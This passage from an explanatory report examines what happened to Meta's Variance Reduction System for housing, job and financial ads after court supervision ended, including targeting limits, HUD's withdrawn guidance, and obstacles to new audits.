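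If supervision ended on schedule, Meta no longer has to prove to a court that it meets the targets. Meta may have kept the system anyway, since it had already chosen to extend it to job and credit ads. The audit's results suggest that switching the system off would lower advertisers' costs, and outsiders would have to run new test ads to detect the change.

The limits on targeting survived. Meta's May 2026 rules still apply them to US housing, job and financial ads and also bar Lookalike audiences, but they do not mention the VRS. Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026) shows that these ad categories remained in use a month after the supervision date. From 29 July, advertisers who create or copy certain campaigns in these categories must state whether they are using Advantage+ Audience, the automated targeting tool. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes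 to companies' terms, recorded the categories on Meta's help page in September.

Federal pressure has meanwhile weakened. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported that HUD withdrew its 2024 guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to ads on digital platforms. The withdrawal does not change the Act itself.

It is similarly unclear whether the VRS covered insurance and other financial ads. In January 2025 Meta replaced its credit label with a broader one, "financial products and services", and Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* requires advertisers who use it to follow the same kind of audience restrictions as housing and job advertisers. Imana and colleagues expected the VRS to apply to insurance and financial ads from then on, but Meta's rules confirm only the targeting limits, not the correction to delivery. Homeowners' and mortgage insurance fall under Meta's housing label instead, according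 to ConductAtlas, so the VRS should have covered those ads while it was running.

A new audit could show whether the system still works, and for which labels, but it may be harder to run. Meta announced in its *2024 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* that certain uploaded customer lists would become ineligible for housing, job and financial campaigns from March 2025. Imana and colleagues built all their audiences from uploaded lists of voters. If Meta rejects voter lists, auditors will need another way to learn the race of the people who see a labelled ad.
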